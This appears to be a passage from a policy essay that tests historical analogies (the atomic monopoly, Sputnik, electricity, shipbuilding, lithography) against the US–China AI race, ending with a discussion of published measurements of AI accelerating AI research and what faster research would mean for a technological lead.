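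Those who expect a durable lead point to the cost of data centres, chip controls and the difficulty of replacing AI built into office software. Abiri responds with test results that show the American lead shrinking. In January 2024 the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. By February 2025 it was 1.7% ahead, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power and almost twelve times as much private investment in AI. On a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year.

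The test's ceiling explains some of that last fall. Later measurements support Abiri's view that China matches each American advance within months. But American companies have kept producing new advances, and China has not caught up.

On the second assumption, Abiri offers a historical case of his own, claiming that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD rather than killing the car industry. Public loans, subsidies or tax credits also helped both companies, so the standards were at most part of the cause.

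Abiri and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about what a lead could achieve, and less about how long it will last. Abiri concedes that giving up regulation might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive security benefits. Aschenbrenner thinks a year would bring them. The historical cases cannot show who is right, because that depends on how much AI can do in that year.

People who doubt the idea of a decisive lead also cite the atomic monopoly. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, points out that it lasted only four years, and claims that many of the bomb's developers had expected a lasting advantage. General Groves did, but Bush and Conant had forecast three or four years. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, credits American success in the Cold War more to diplomacy than to nuclear superiority. He wants a presidential council or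 congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should be for.

Others look to the decades after the nuclear monopoly ended. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the ways the superpowers made their nuclear rivalry more stable. They advise the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled attacks, regardless of who develops AGI first. In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) think the early Cold War may be the closest precedent, because several powerful technologies arrived together and governments took decades to adjust. Strategists at that time relied on nuclear scientists for technical facts, and Pruet and colleagues ask AI laboratories to provide the same help by settling questions such as how much AI will speed up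 military research.

### From Sputnik to DeepSeek

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, just under four months before the first American one. Sputnik weighed about 84 kilograms and the American satellite 14, so the difference in rocket power was larger than the dates suggest. But American intelligence found in 1961 that the fear that the Soviet Union was also far ahead in missiles was mistaken.

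Politicians used the alarm to win support for new institutions and spending. Within a year the United States had created the space agency NASA and a military agency for advanced research. Congress had also voted money for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages.

People have since used "Sputnik moment" to call for a similar effort. In January 2011 President Barack Obama used it to ask Congress for investment in biomedical research, information technology and clean energy. The investor Marc Andreessen applied it to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, used it within days to call for more action by both parties. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares Schumer's speech with coverage by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had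 put China in front.

The comparison of R1 with Sputnik got the order of the two countries wrong. The Soviet Union was ahead in 1957, but R1 was, by Raschka's measure, about four months behind the first American model to reach its level. Americans were surprised that a little-known Chinese company had come so close and had apparently spent so little.

People drew conflicting conclusions about policy from DeepSeek's R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it proved that President Trump had been right to cancel the previous administration's AI safety order. A committee of the House of Representatives treated it as a sign that chips were getting past export controls. Xinhua said it had shattered the illusion that such controls could hold China back. Chinese engineers discussing the model online were more cautious and noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

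Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race reinforces itself because it justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof that a race is under way. The years after Sputnik offer some support for this, since the United States built hundreds of missiles partly to close a gap that did not exist.

### Electricity and machine tools

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Senate in May 2025 that the countries that gain most from a technology are often not the ones that invent it. Smith (2025), in *Winning the AI race*, said the United States overtook Britain because it put electricity and machine tools to work more broadly than any other country. The argument follows Ding's book, which Microsoft's *The next great GPT* (2024) had praised the previous October. (The title uses the letters to mean general-purpose technology.)

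Smith asked Congress for AI training in schools and colleges, half a million new electricians within ten years, faster permits for power lines and data centres, more research funding and a policy of exporting AI to allies. His history is right about machine tools but wrong about electricity, which came into wide use too late to explain America's rise. Ding's cases support the call for training but not the call for faster data centre permits, which may be a good idea for other reasons.

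Ding's own recommendations are more modest. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), he suggested broad engineering training and vouchers that small firms could use to buy technical help from universities or leading companies. He also thought AI might take four decades to affect national productivity, which gives little reason to hurry.

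In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), Huang said that electricity came from Britain but the United States applied it faster and more broadly. He also said that American companies should not concede the Chinese market, because China would then develop a full set of AI technology and export it. Earlier that year, Quartz reported his remark that the United States had to "maximize AI diffusion" to stay in the lead.

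However, if the country that uses a technology most also benefits most from it, selling better chips to China helps a rival. Huang's conclusion therefore also depends on China soon having plenty of good chips anyway. He said China's chip industry was doubling every year, but Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei suggest that Chinese chips will remain scarce and several years behind for the rest of the decade.

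*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, applies the history of electricity to countries outside the AI race. It argues that the image of an arms race makes these countries think they must choose between the United States and China. Because electricity needed many other investments before it raised productivity, the essay recommends ordinary industrial policy, including government purchases that favour domestic suppliers, support for open-source models and stricter competition law.

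### Ships and lost capacity

People who cite shipbuilding usually warn that a country can lose an industry it later needs. The clearest recent examples come from debates about shipbuilding itself. In December 2024 members of Congress from both parties, led in the Senate by Mark Kelly and Todd Young, introduced the SHIPS for America Act to subsidise American yards and expand the merchant fleet. On 4 March 2025 President Trump told Congress that the country "used to make so many ships" and promised a White House shipbuilding office and tax incentives. An executive order the following month contrasted America's tiny share of commercial shipbuilding with China's.

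The American case fits the warning less well than the British one. Britain had led the world market for decades, whereas the United States in the 20th century had wartime capacity but hardly any commercial lead to lose.

Huang made a similar argument about American industry in general, without mentioning ships. He told CSIS that the United States had let its factories move abroad and now needed more energy for chip plants and data centres, and that China had twice as much energy. But how much a country suffers from losing an industry depends on whether foreigners will still sell it those goods. British shipowners could buy Japanese ships, but China cannot buy ASML's best machines.

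### The industrial revolutions that China missed

Chinese leaders often blame the country's decline in the 19th century on its failure to industrialise. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *New round of techno-scientific revolution and industrial transformation*, they also observe that the two dominant powers of the past three centuries, Britain and the United States, were the leading innovators. Chinese schoolchildren learn the lesson as "the backward will be beaten". Leaders now think China has its first chance in centuries to join a technological revolution at the start.

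In *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021), a speech to scientists in May 2018, President Xi Jinping says that some historical crossroads recur but others are fleeting. The Trump administration was then threatening China's access to foreign components. Xi lists China's weaknesses, including advanced chips, machine tools and basic software, and warns that a country cannot count on buying core technologies when it needs them. He calls for more basic research, reform of scientific institutions and Chinese control of those technologies.

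In China Daily's *Build China into a World Leader in Science and Technology* (2021), Xi Jinping refers to the countries that modernised by making the best use of earlier scientific and technological revolutions. Extracts from his speeches in China Daily's *Make China a Global Center for Science and Innovation* (2021) add that China might fall even further behind developed countries if it fails.

The history of late industrialisers only partly supports this emphasis on self-reliance, because Japan and South Korea relied heavily on foreign technology to catch up. Xi does say China should innovate in an open environment. But a country that faces export controls has more reason to make its own technology than Japan had in the 1880s, when British firms were willing to sell it theirs.

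Other Chinese officials draw a lesson closer to Ding's. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links this view to the government's AI+ Initiative, which focuses on using AI across industries and does not mention superintelligence. But in the *People's Daily* in February 2025, the computer scientist Gao Wen sounded more like an American official, calling AI a "commanding height" in the competition between major powers.

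In 1969 the British historian Joseph Needham asked why the Industrial Revolution had happened in Europe and not in China, which had led the world in technology until the 15th century. In a Hong Kong lecture that Chow (2026) reports in *The AI industrial revolution*, Erik Baark, a historian of Chinese innovation, proposed asking instead why China can now contribute so much to global science.

Some Western writers think China is already the new industrial Britain. *Beijing sees AI as the foundation of a new industrial age*, an essay in the British magazine The Critic, compares America to 18th-century Russia. The engineer Ivan Polzunov built a steam engine in Russia in the 1760s, but the country's ironworks had cheap water power and did not adopt it. Britain combined steam with coal mines, canals, ironworks and finance. The writer thinks China is combining AI with data centres, power grids and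 factories in the same way, while America invents the technology but struggles to integrate it.

Russia is a poor analogy for the United States, whose AI companies have customers worldwide and earn far more from AI than China's do. China may well be ahead in factories and power supply. But the evidence on adoption across the economy is too weak to support comparing either country to Britain.

### One British history, several policies

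The table sets out how differently people use Britain's rise and decline.

| Who | What they take from the history | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | Countries that industrialised pulled away from the rest | Deregulation, infrastructure and technology exports |
| Smith | America overtook Britain by using technology more widely | Training, faster permits and exports to allies |
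| Huang, at CSIS | America made more of electricity than Britain did | Competing for the Chinese market |
| The Critic | Britain built an economy around steam | Building infrastructure that spreads AI |
| Xi | Countries rose through industrial revolutions, and China missed its chance | Chinese control of core technologies |

Most of these accounts can be true at once, because Britain rose, led and fell behind over about 150 years and each speaker covers a different part of that period. The policies are harder to reconcile, especially on exports. A supporter of export controls could point out that Britain sold textile machines to Japan, which later overtook it in cloth exports. An opponent could reply that Britain's earlier ban on machinery exports had failed to keep its inventions at home.

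### Who gains from each conclusion

Many of these speakers have money at stake. According to Transformer, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory after the government began requiring export licences.

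Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion on data centres in the year of Smith's testimony. Gibson, a South African technology reporter, describes Smith giving South African officials and executives the same history of industrial revolutions. Microsoft sells AI in most countries, so it would benefit if every country followed the advice to adopt AI quickly. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, which would slow the Chinese laboratories it competes with.

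The image of a race has also helped companies win contracts and resist regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Scale AI and Palantir warned of Chinese competition while seeking Pentagon contracts, and both won large ones. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that claimed a proposed California safety law would let China take the lead.

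Critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and has also funded research groups that influenced American policy on China. Abiri works at Peking University, a Chinese state institution. Most arguments come from interested parties, so rejecting them all would leave few to consider.

A person's financial interest is a reason to check what they have left out, but it doesn't make their premises false. The interest may even follow from the belief, since someone who sincerely expected AI to need vast amounts of power and chips would have good reason to invest in them. Ding, who does not sell chips, supports Huang's claim that the United States gained more from using technology than from inventing it. Huang's argument is weak where it moves from that claim to selling chips to China, and it would be equally weak if Nvidia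 had no customers there.

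## Where the analogies mislead, and how to test one

Many people who compare AI with electricity or the atomic bomb have a financial interest, but officials without one have also misused history. The best-studied example is the American decision to fight in Vietnam.

### Munich, Korea and Vietnam

In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents to explain why President Lyndon Johnson sent large numbers of troops to Vietnam in 1965. Khong argues that officials used historical analogies to decide what to do, as well as to justify their policy. The three that mattered most were Munich, the Korean War and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954.

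At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a year later he started a world war. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note that President Johnson wrote to himself while deciding about Vietnam, which began "To give in = another Munich". Johnson could infer from the comparison that the stakes were enormous, that fighting was right and that a small war now would prevent a larger one later. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, warned him repeatedly that Vietnam was not another Munich.

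The Korean War helps explain how Johnson fought in Vietnam. American troops had saved South Korea, but China joined the war when they advanced towards its border. Johnson sent troops to South Vietnam without invading the North, and increased the bombing gradually. George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed the war, thought the French defeat was a better comparison. He listed ways in which Vietnam differed from Korea, where the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable local government to defend and an open invasion to repel. Ball failed to persuade Johnson, and the United States went on to lose the war.

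The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* is more sceptical, arguing that people who use analogies usually have a motive already. That may be true of Munich, which can justify almost any show of force. A prior motive explains less well why Johnson chose a limited war, the point on which Khong's account is most convincing.

The lesson of Munich also depends on the untestable claim that Hitler would have backed down if Britain had stood firm. Some lessons about technology have the same weakness. For example, nobody can test whether Britain would have kept its shipbuilding lead if it had modernised its yards in 1950.

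### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, two Harvard professors who taught government officials how to use history, proposed a way to test analogies in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. An official first writes down what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what is presumed. When somebody suggests a historical comparison, the official lists how the two situations are alike and how they differ. Donato explains in *A Framework for Foresight* (2024) that May thought a comparison needed more discussion if either side of the list had fewer than three entries.

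According to Garzon (2023), in *Book Review of Thinking Time*, the book's main example is President Harry Truman's response to the invasion of South Korea in 1950. Truman recalled Japan's seizure of Manchuria, Italy's attack on Ethiopia and Germany's annexation of Austria, as The Good Men Project also describes. In all three cases an aggressor had succeeded because nobody stopped it, so the second and third cases made the lesson feel more certain without testing it.

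Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new evidence would change a presumption. They call this Alexander's question, after a doctor who raised it in 1976, when the American government was planning to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. Their example of history used well is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy's advisers dropped a comparison with the Suez crisis but took seriously the objection that a surprise air strike on Cuba would resemble Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

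A list of similarities and differences does not show which ones matter. In Quartz's *Could World War III be coming?*, the political scientist Graham Allison used May's method to compare the China and America of 2014 with the Europe of 1914. He found seven similarities and seven differences, and concluded that war was more likely than he had thought but still unlikely. One of the differences was nuclear weapons, which could easily outweigh all seven similarities. To weigh similarities against differences, we need some idea of what causes the outcome. A related suggestion, from an essay for E-International Relations, is to draw on more cases and compare mechanisms rather than countries.

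### Five errors about technology leads

The first error is to choose cases by their outcome. Citing British shipbuilding because Britain lost its lead doesn't show how often leaders lose their leads.

The choice of start or end date can also determine how long a lead appears to have lasted. China's delay in matching the F-22 fighter, for example, can be measured as either twenty years or twelve. Using the same event for both countries, such as entry into service, avoids this problem. If a lead has not ended, its length so far is only a minimum.

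People also switch between meanings of "lead" in the middle of an argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a Chinese lead in AI would allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, lists a dozen things that leading in AI could mean and objects that a better model does not supply the minerals, factories or trained units that drones require. Amodei's argument starts with the best model and ends with the largest or most capable force. China could probably build such a force because it already makes most of the world's small drones, but it would have that manufacturing capacity even if its models were behind.

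A fourth error is to carry over calendar time from a period when the pace of change was different. Someone who expects a rival to take 49 months to match an AI system, because the Soviet Union took that long to match the American atomic bomb, assumes that research still moves at its 1940s speed. Dividing the whole figure by ten can be just as misleading. Suppose that a quarter of those 49 months went on research and the rest on obtaining uranium and building plants. If research became ten times faster and the other work no faster, the lag would fall to about 38 months, rather than the five that dividing by ten gives.

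Finally, people treat a whole technology as one industry. Someone who warns that America could lose AI as Britain lost shipbuilding may mean the models, the chips that run them or the firms that use them. Rivals copy these at very different speeds, so one historical case is unlikely to fit them all.

### Comparing the parts of AI with the historical cases

The table compares three parts of AI (models, chips and data centres, and adoption) with four historical cases on features that affected how long earlier leads lasted or how much they mattered.

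| | Copying the knowledge | Physical capacity needed | Feedback from being ahead | Breadth of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipbuilding | Slow at first, easy once mature | High | Moderate, then weak | One industry |
| Atomic bomb | Fairly easy, with spies | High | Weak | Military |
| EUV lithography | Very slow | High | Strong | One industry, whose chips go everywhere |
| Electricity | Easy for machines, slow for factory redesign | High | Moderate | Nearly every industry |
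| AI models | A matter of months | High to train, low to copy | Possibly strong | Nearly every industry |
| Chips and data centres | Slow for chips, easy for data centres | Very high | Strong for chips, weak for data centres | Mainly computing, which serves every industry |
| AI adoption | Easy for software, slow for reorganisation | Moderate | Moderate | Nearly every industry |

On the first two features, AI models most resemble the atomic bomb. In both cases, a follower learned a great deal just from knowing that the method worked but still needed a large plant to use it. Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the US Army's Cyber Institute, makes this comparison in an essay for the Modern War Institute and argues that ideas spread even faster in AI. Researchers posted about 12,500 AI papers on the main public archive in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. China also depends less on foreign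 training than French ironmasters did when they recruited Welsh workers. Nearly all of the roughly 200 researchers who wrote the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model had studied at Chinese universities, almost half of them only in China.

The comparison with the bomb fails on ease of copying. Even with a stolen design, Soviet engineers needed years to build a bomb, and each additional bomb required its own plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can run as many copies as the available chips allow. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, programmers produced improved versions within weeks.

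Dotterrer also argues that governments cannot restrict chips the way they restrict material for nuclear bombs, because chips are ordinary commercial goods. He is right that chip controls leak, since smugglers have supplied about a third of the compute inside China. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the best chips, whereas many countries have uranium. American controls have left China with far less compute than it wants.

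Lithography is the closest analogy for chips, and it is also one of the steps in making them. In both industries, much of the knowledge is tacit, and income from one generation of products pays for the next. The earlier history of memory chips is a better guide to what might happen if export controls ended. Japanese and Korean firms caught up when they could license designs and buy equipment, which China can now do only in part.

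The adoption of AI resembles that of electricity, because each industry has to work out for itself how to reorganise around the technology. The first step is much faster with AI, since a firm can start using a chatbot on the computers it already has, while a factory had to install wiring and motors. But the later steps may still be slow. According to Dotterrer, the Pentagon has ordered its staff to integrate new commercial models within thirty days of release. Yet army officers who join a programme to train AI specialists are less likely to be promoted than other officers, because the programme takes up the years when they would normally hold the posts required for promotion. The army had similar trouble keeping electricians before the First World War.

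### Is shipbuilding a better match for data centres than for models?

Data centres have three of the four features of modern shipbuilding. Many firms know how to build them, building them takes a lot of land, equipment and money, and having built one gives a firm only a modest advantage in building the next. Data centres serve many more industries than ships do, but that has little effect on which country builds the most.

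AI models resemble ships in at most one way, which is that knowledge of how to make them spreads easily, as it does in a mature shipbuilding industry. Copying a model costs almost nothing, whereas the second ship of a design takes nearly as much steel as the first. Being ahead may also help much more in AI, because AI can assist with AI research, while Barwick and colleagues found no learning by doing in China's shipyards.

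Chips are a more complicated match. They resemble shipbuilding between 1870 and 1900, when the skills were new and American yards struggled even after metal became affordable, but not the shipbuilding industry that China entered with subsidies a century later. Anyone who uses shipbuilding as a warning about chips therefore has to specify which period they mean.

Even data centres differ from shipyards in at least three important ways. Withholding one foreign part would not stop a Chinese shipyard from building a bulk carrier, but the United States can withhold the best chips from Chinese data centres. A shipyard can use the same cranes and docks for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years, so a country has to keep buying them to stay ahead. A Chinese laboratory can also rent a data centre in Malaysia, moving only data.

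The difference in chips matters most. Dotterrer reports that China has more than twice as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States and is adding it fifteen times faster. This should help China build and power data centres, the part of the work that resembles shipbuilding. However, American companies spend about five times as much on data centres, and China is short of good chips, the part that resembles lithography. The history of shipbuilding therefore suggests that if China obtained enough good chips and its government paid for the buildings, it could overtake the United States in data centres within a few years, as its shipyards overtook South Korea's. The answer to Alexander's question here would be a China that had plenty of chips but still could not build or power the data centres to use them.

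### The objection that AI has no precedent

The strongest objection to these comparisons is that no earlier technology did its own research. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, machine tools made better machine tools, and engineers use computers to design chips. But people made the discoveries in every case, and a country could speed up research only by training or hiring more of them. If AI can do the research, a country with better AI may also improve it faster. The Belfer Center's *Applied History* treats "unprecedented" as a snap judgement that needs as much checking as "just like" a past case, and some of that checking is now possible for AI.

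Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) presents an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method and results. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. It then had Claude, its own model, investigate how staff did each kind of work and rate how far AI had taken it over. By August Claude was leading about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90%, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

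AI can lead a large share of research without making it much faster. Suppose the index measured working time, and the 26% led by Claude took no time while the rest took as long as before. Research would then be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because Claude's part does take time. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's view in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

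OpenAI's measurements are similarly mixed. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of difficult coding for the software that runs models. In an earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many bottlenecks. By one of those measures, agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a human researcher worked. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays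 for every human research day*, rightly points out that this counts running time, not discoveries.

People still decide which research to pursue, but AI is getting better at that too. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

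Nearly all these figures come from companies measuring themselves, and outside checks have been limited. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

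AI is therefore already speeding up AI research, and its share of the work is growing quickly. But the published measurements do not show an intelligence explosion. The objection is mainly a forecast about the next few years, and it is plausible.

### What history could teach if the forecast is right

Faster research does not by itself lengthen a time lag. Suppose two countries have the same resources, one is six months behind the other, and each country's rate of progress depends only on how good its AI already is. The follower then goes through the same acceleration six months later and stays six months behind. But the performance gap between them grows as research speeds up, because the frontier moves further in six months.

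Copying could shorten the lag, and a shortage of chips could lengthen it, because the follower could run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, which The Decoder describes, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress, so America's roughly sevenfold advantage in compute would matter much more than it does now. The histories of lithography and export controls would also become more relevant, because they concern what a rival can buy, smuggle or build.

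The other two ways a lead can grow in Sytsma's model, learning from wide use and reinvesting profits, also have historical precedents. Jet engine makers and ASML have long benefited from both. But these effects seldom produced an extreme gap on their own in the simulations, so we can learn little from the precedents about how large a lead could become with an intelligence explosion.

Faster research would not immediately give a country more weapons, just as the first atomic test did not immediately give the United States a large stockpile. That delay would shrink only as AI and robots learned to build factories faster, which is a separate forecast from faster research.

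Rivals would also have time to react before the leader had turned its research into weapons. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. The Soviet Union did not start a war to end the American atomic monopoly, but it expected to catch up. A country that expected to fall behind permanently would have more reason to act.

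Governments may also misjudge a lead, as the United States did with the Soviet bomb and Soviet missiles. Such errors would be more dangerous if AI progress became ten times faster. The mistake about missiles lasted about four years, and in a mistake of that length about AI, the technology would advance as much as it would have in forty years at the earlier pace.
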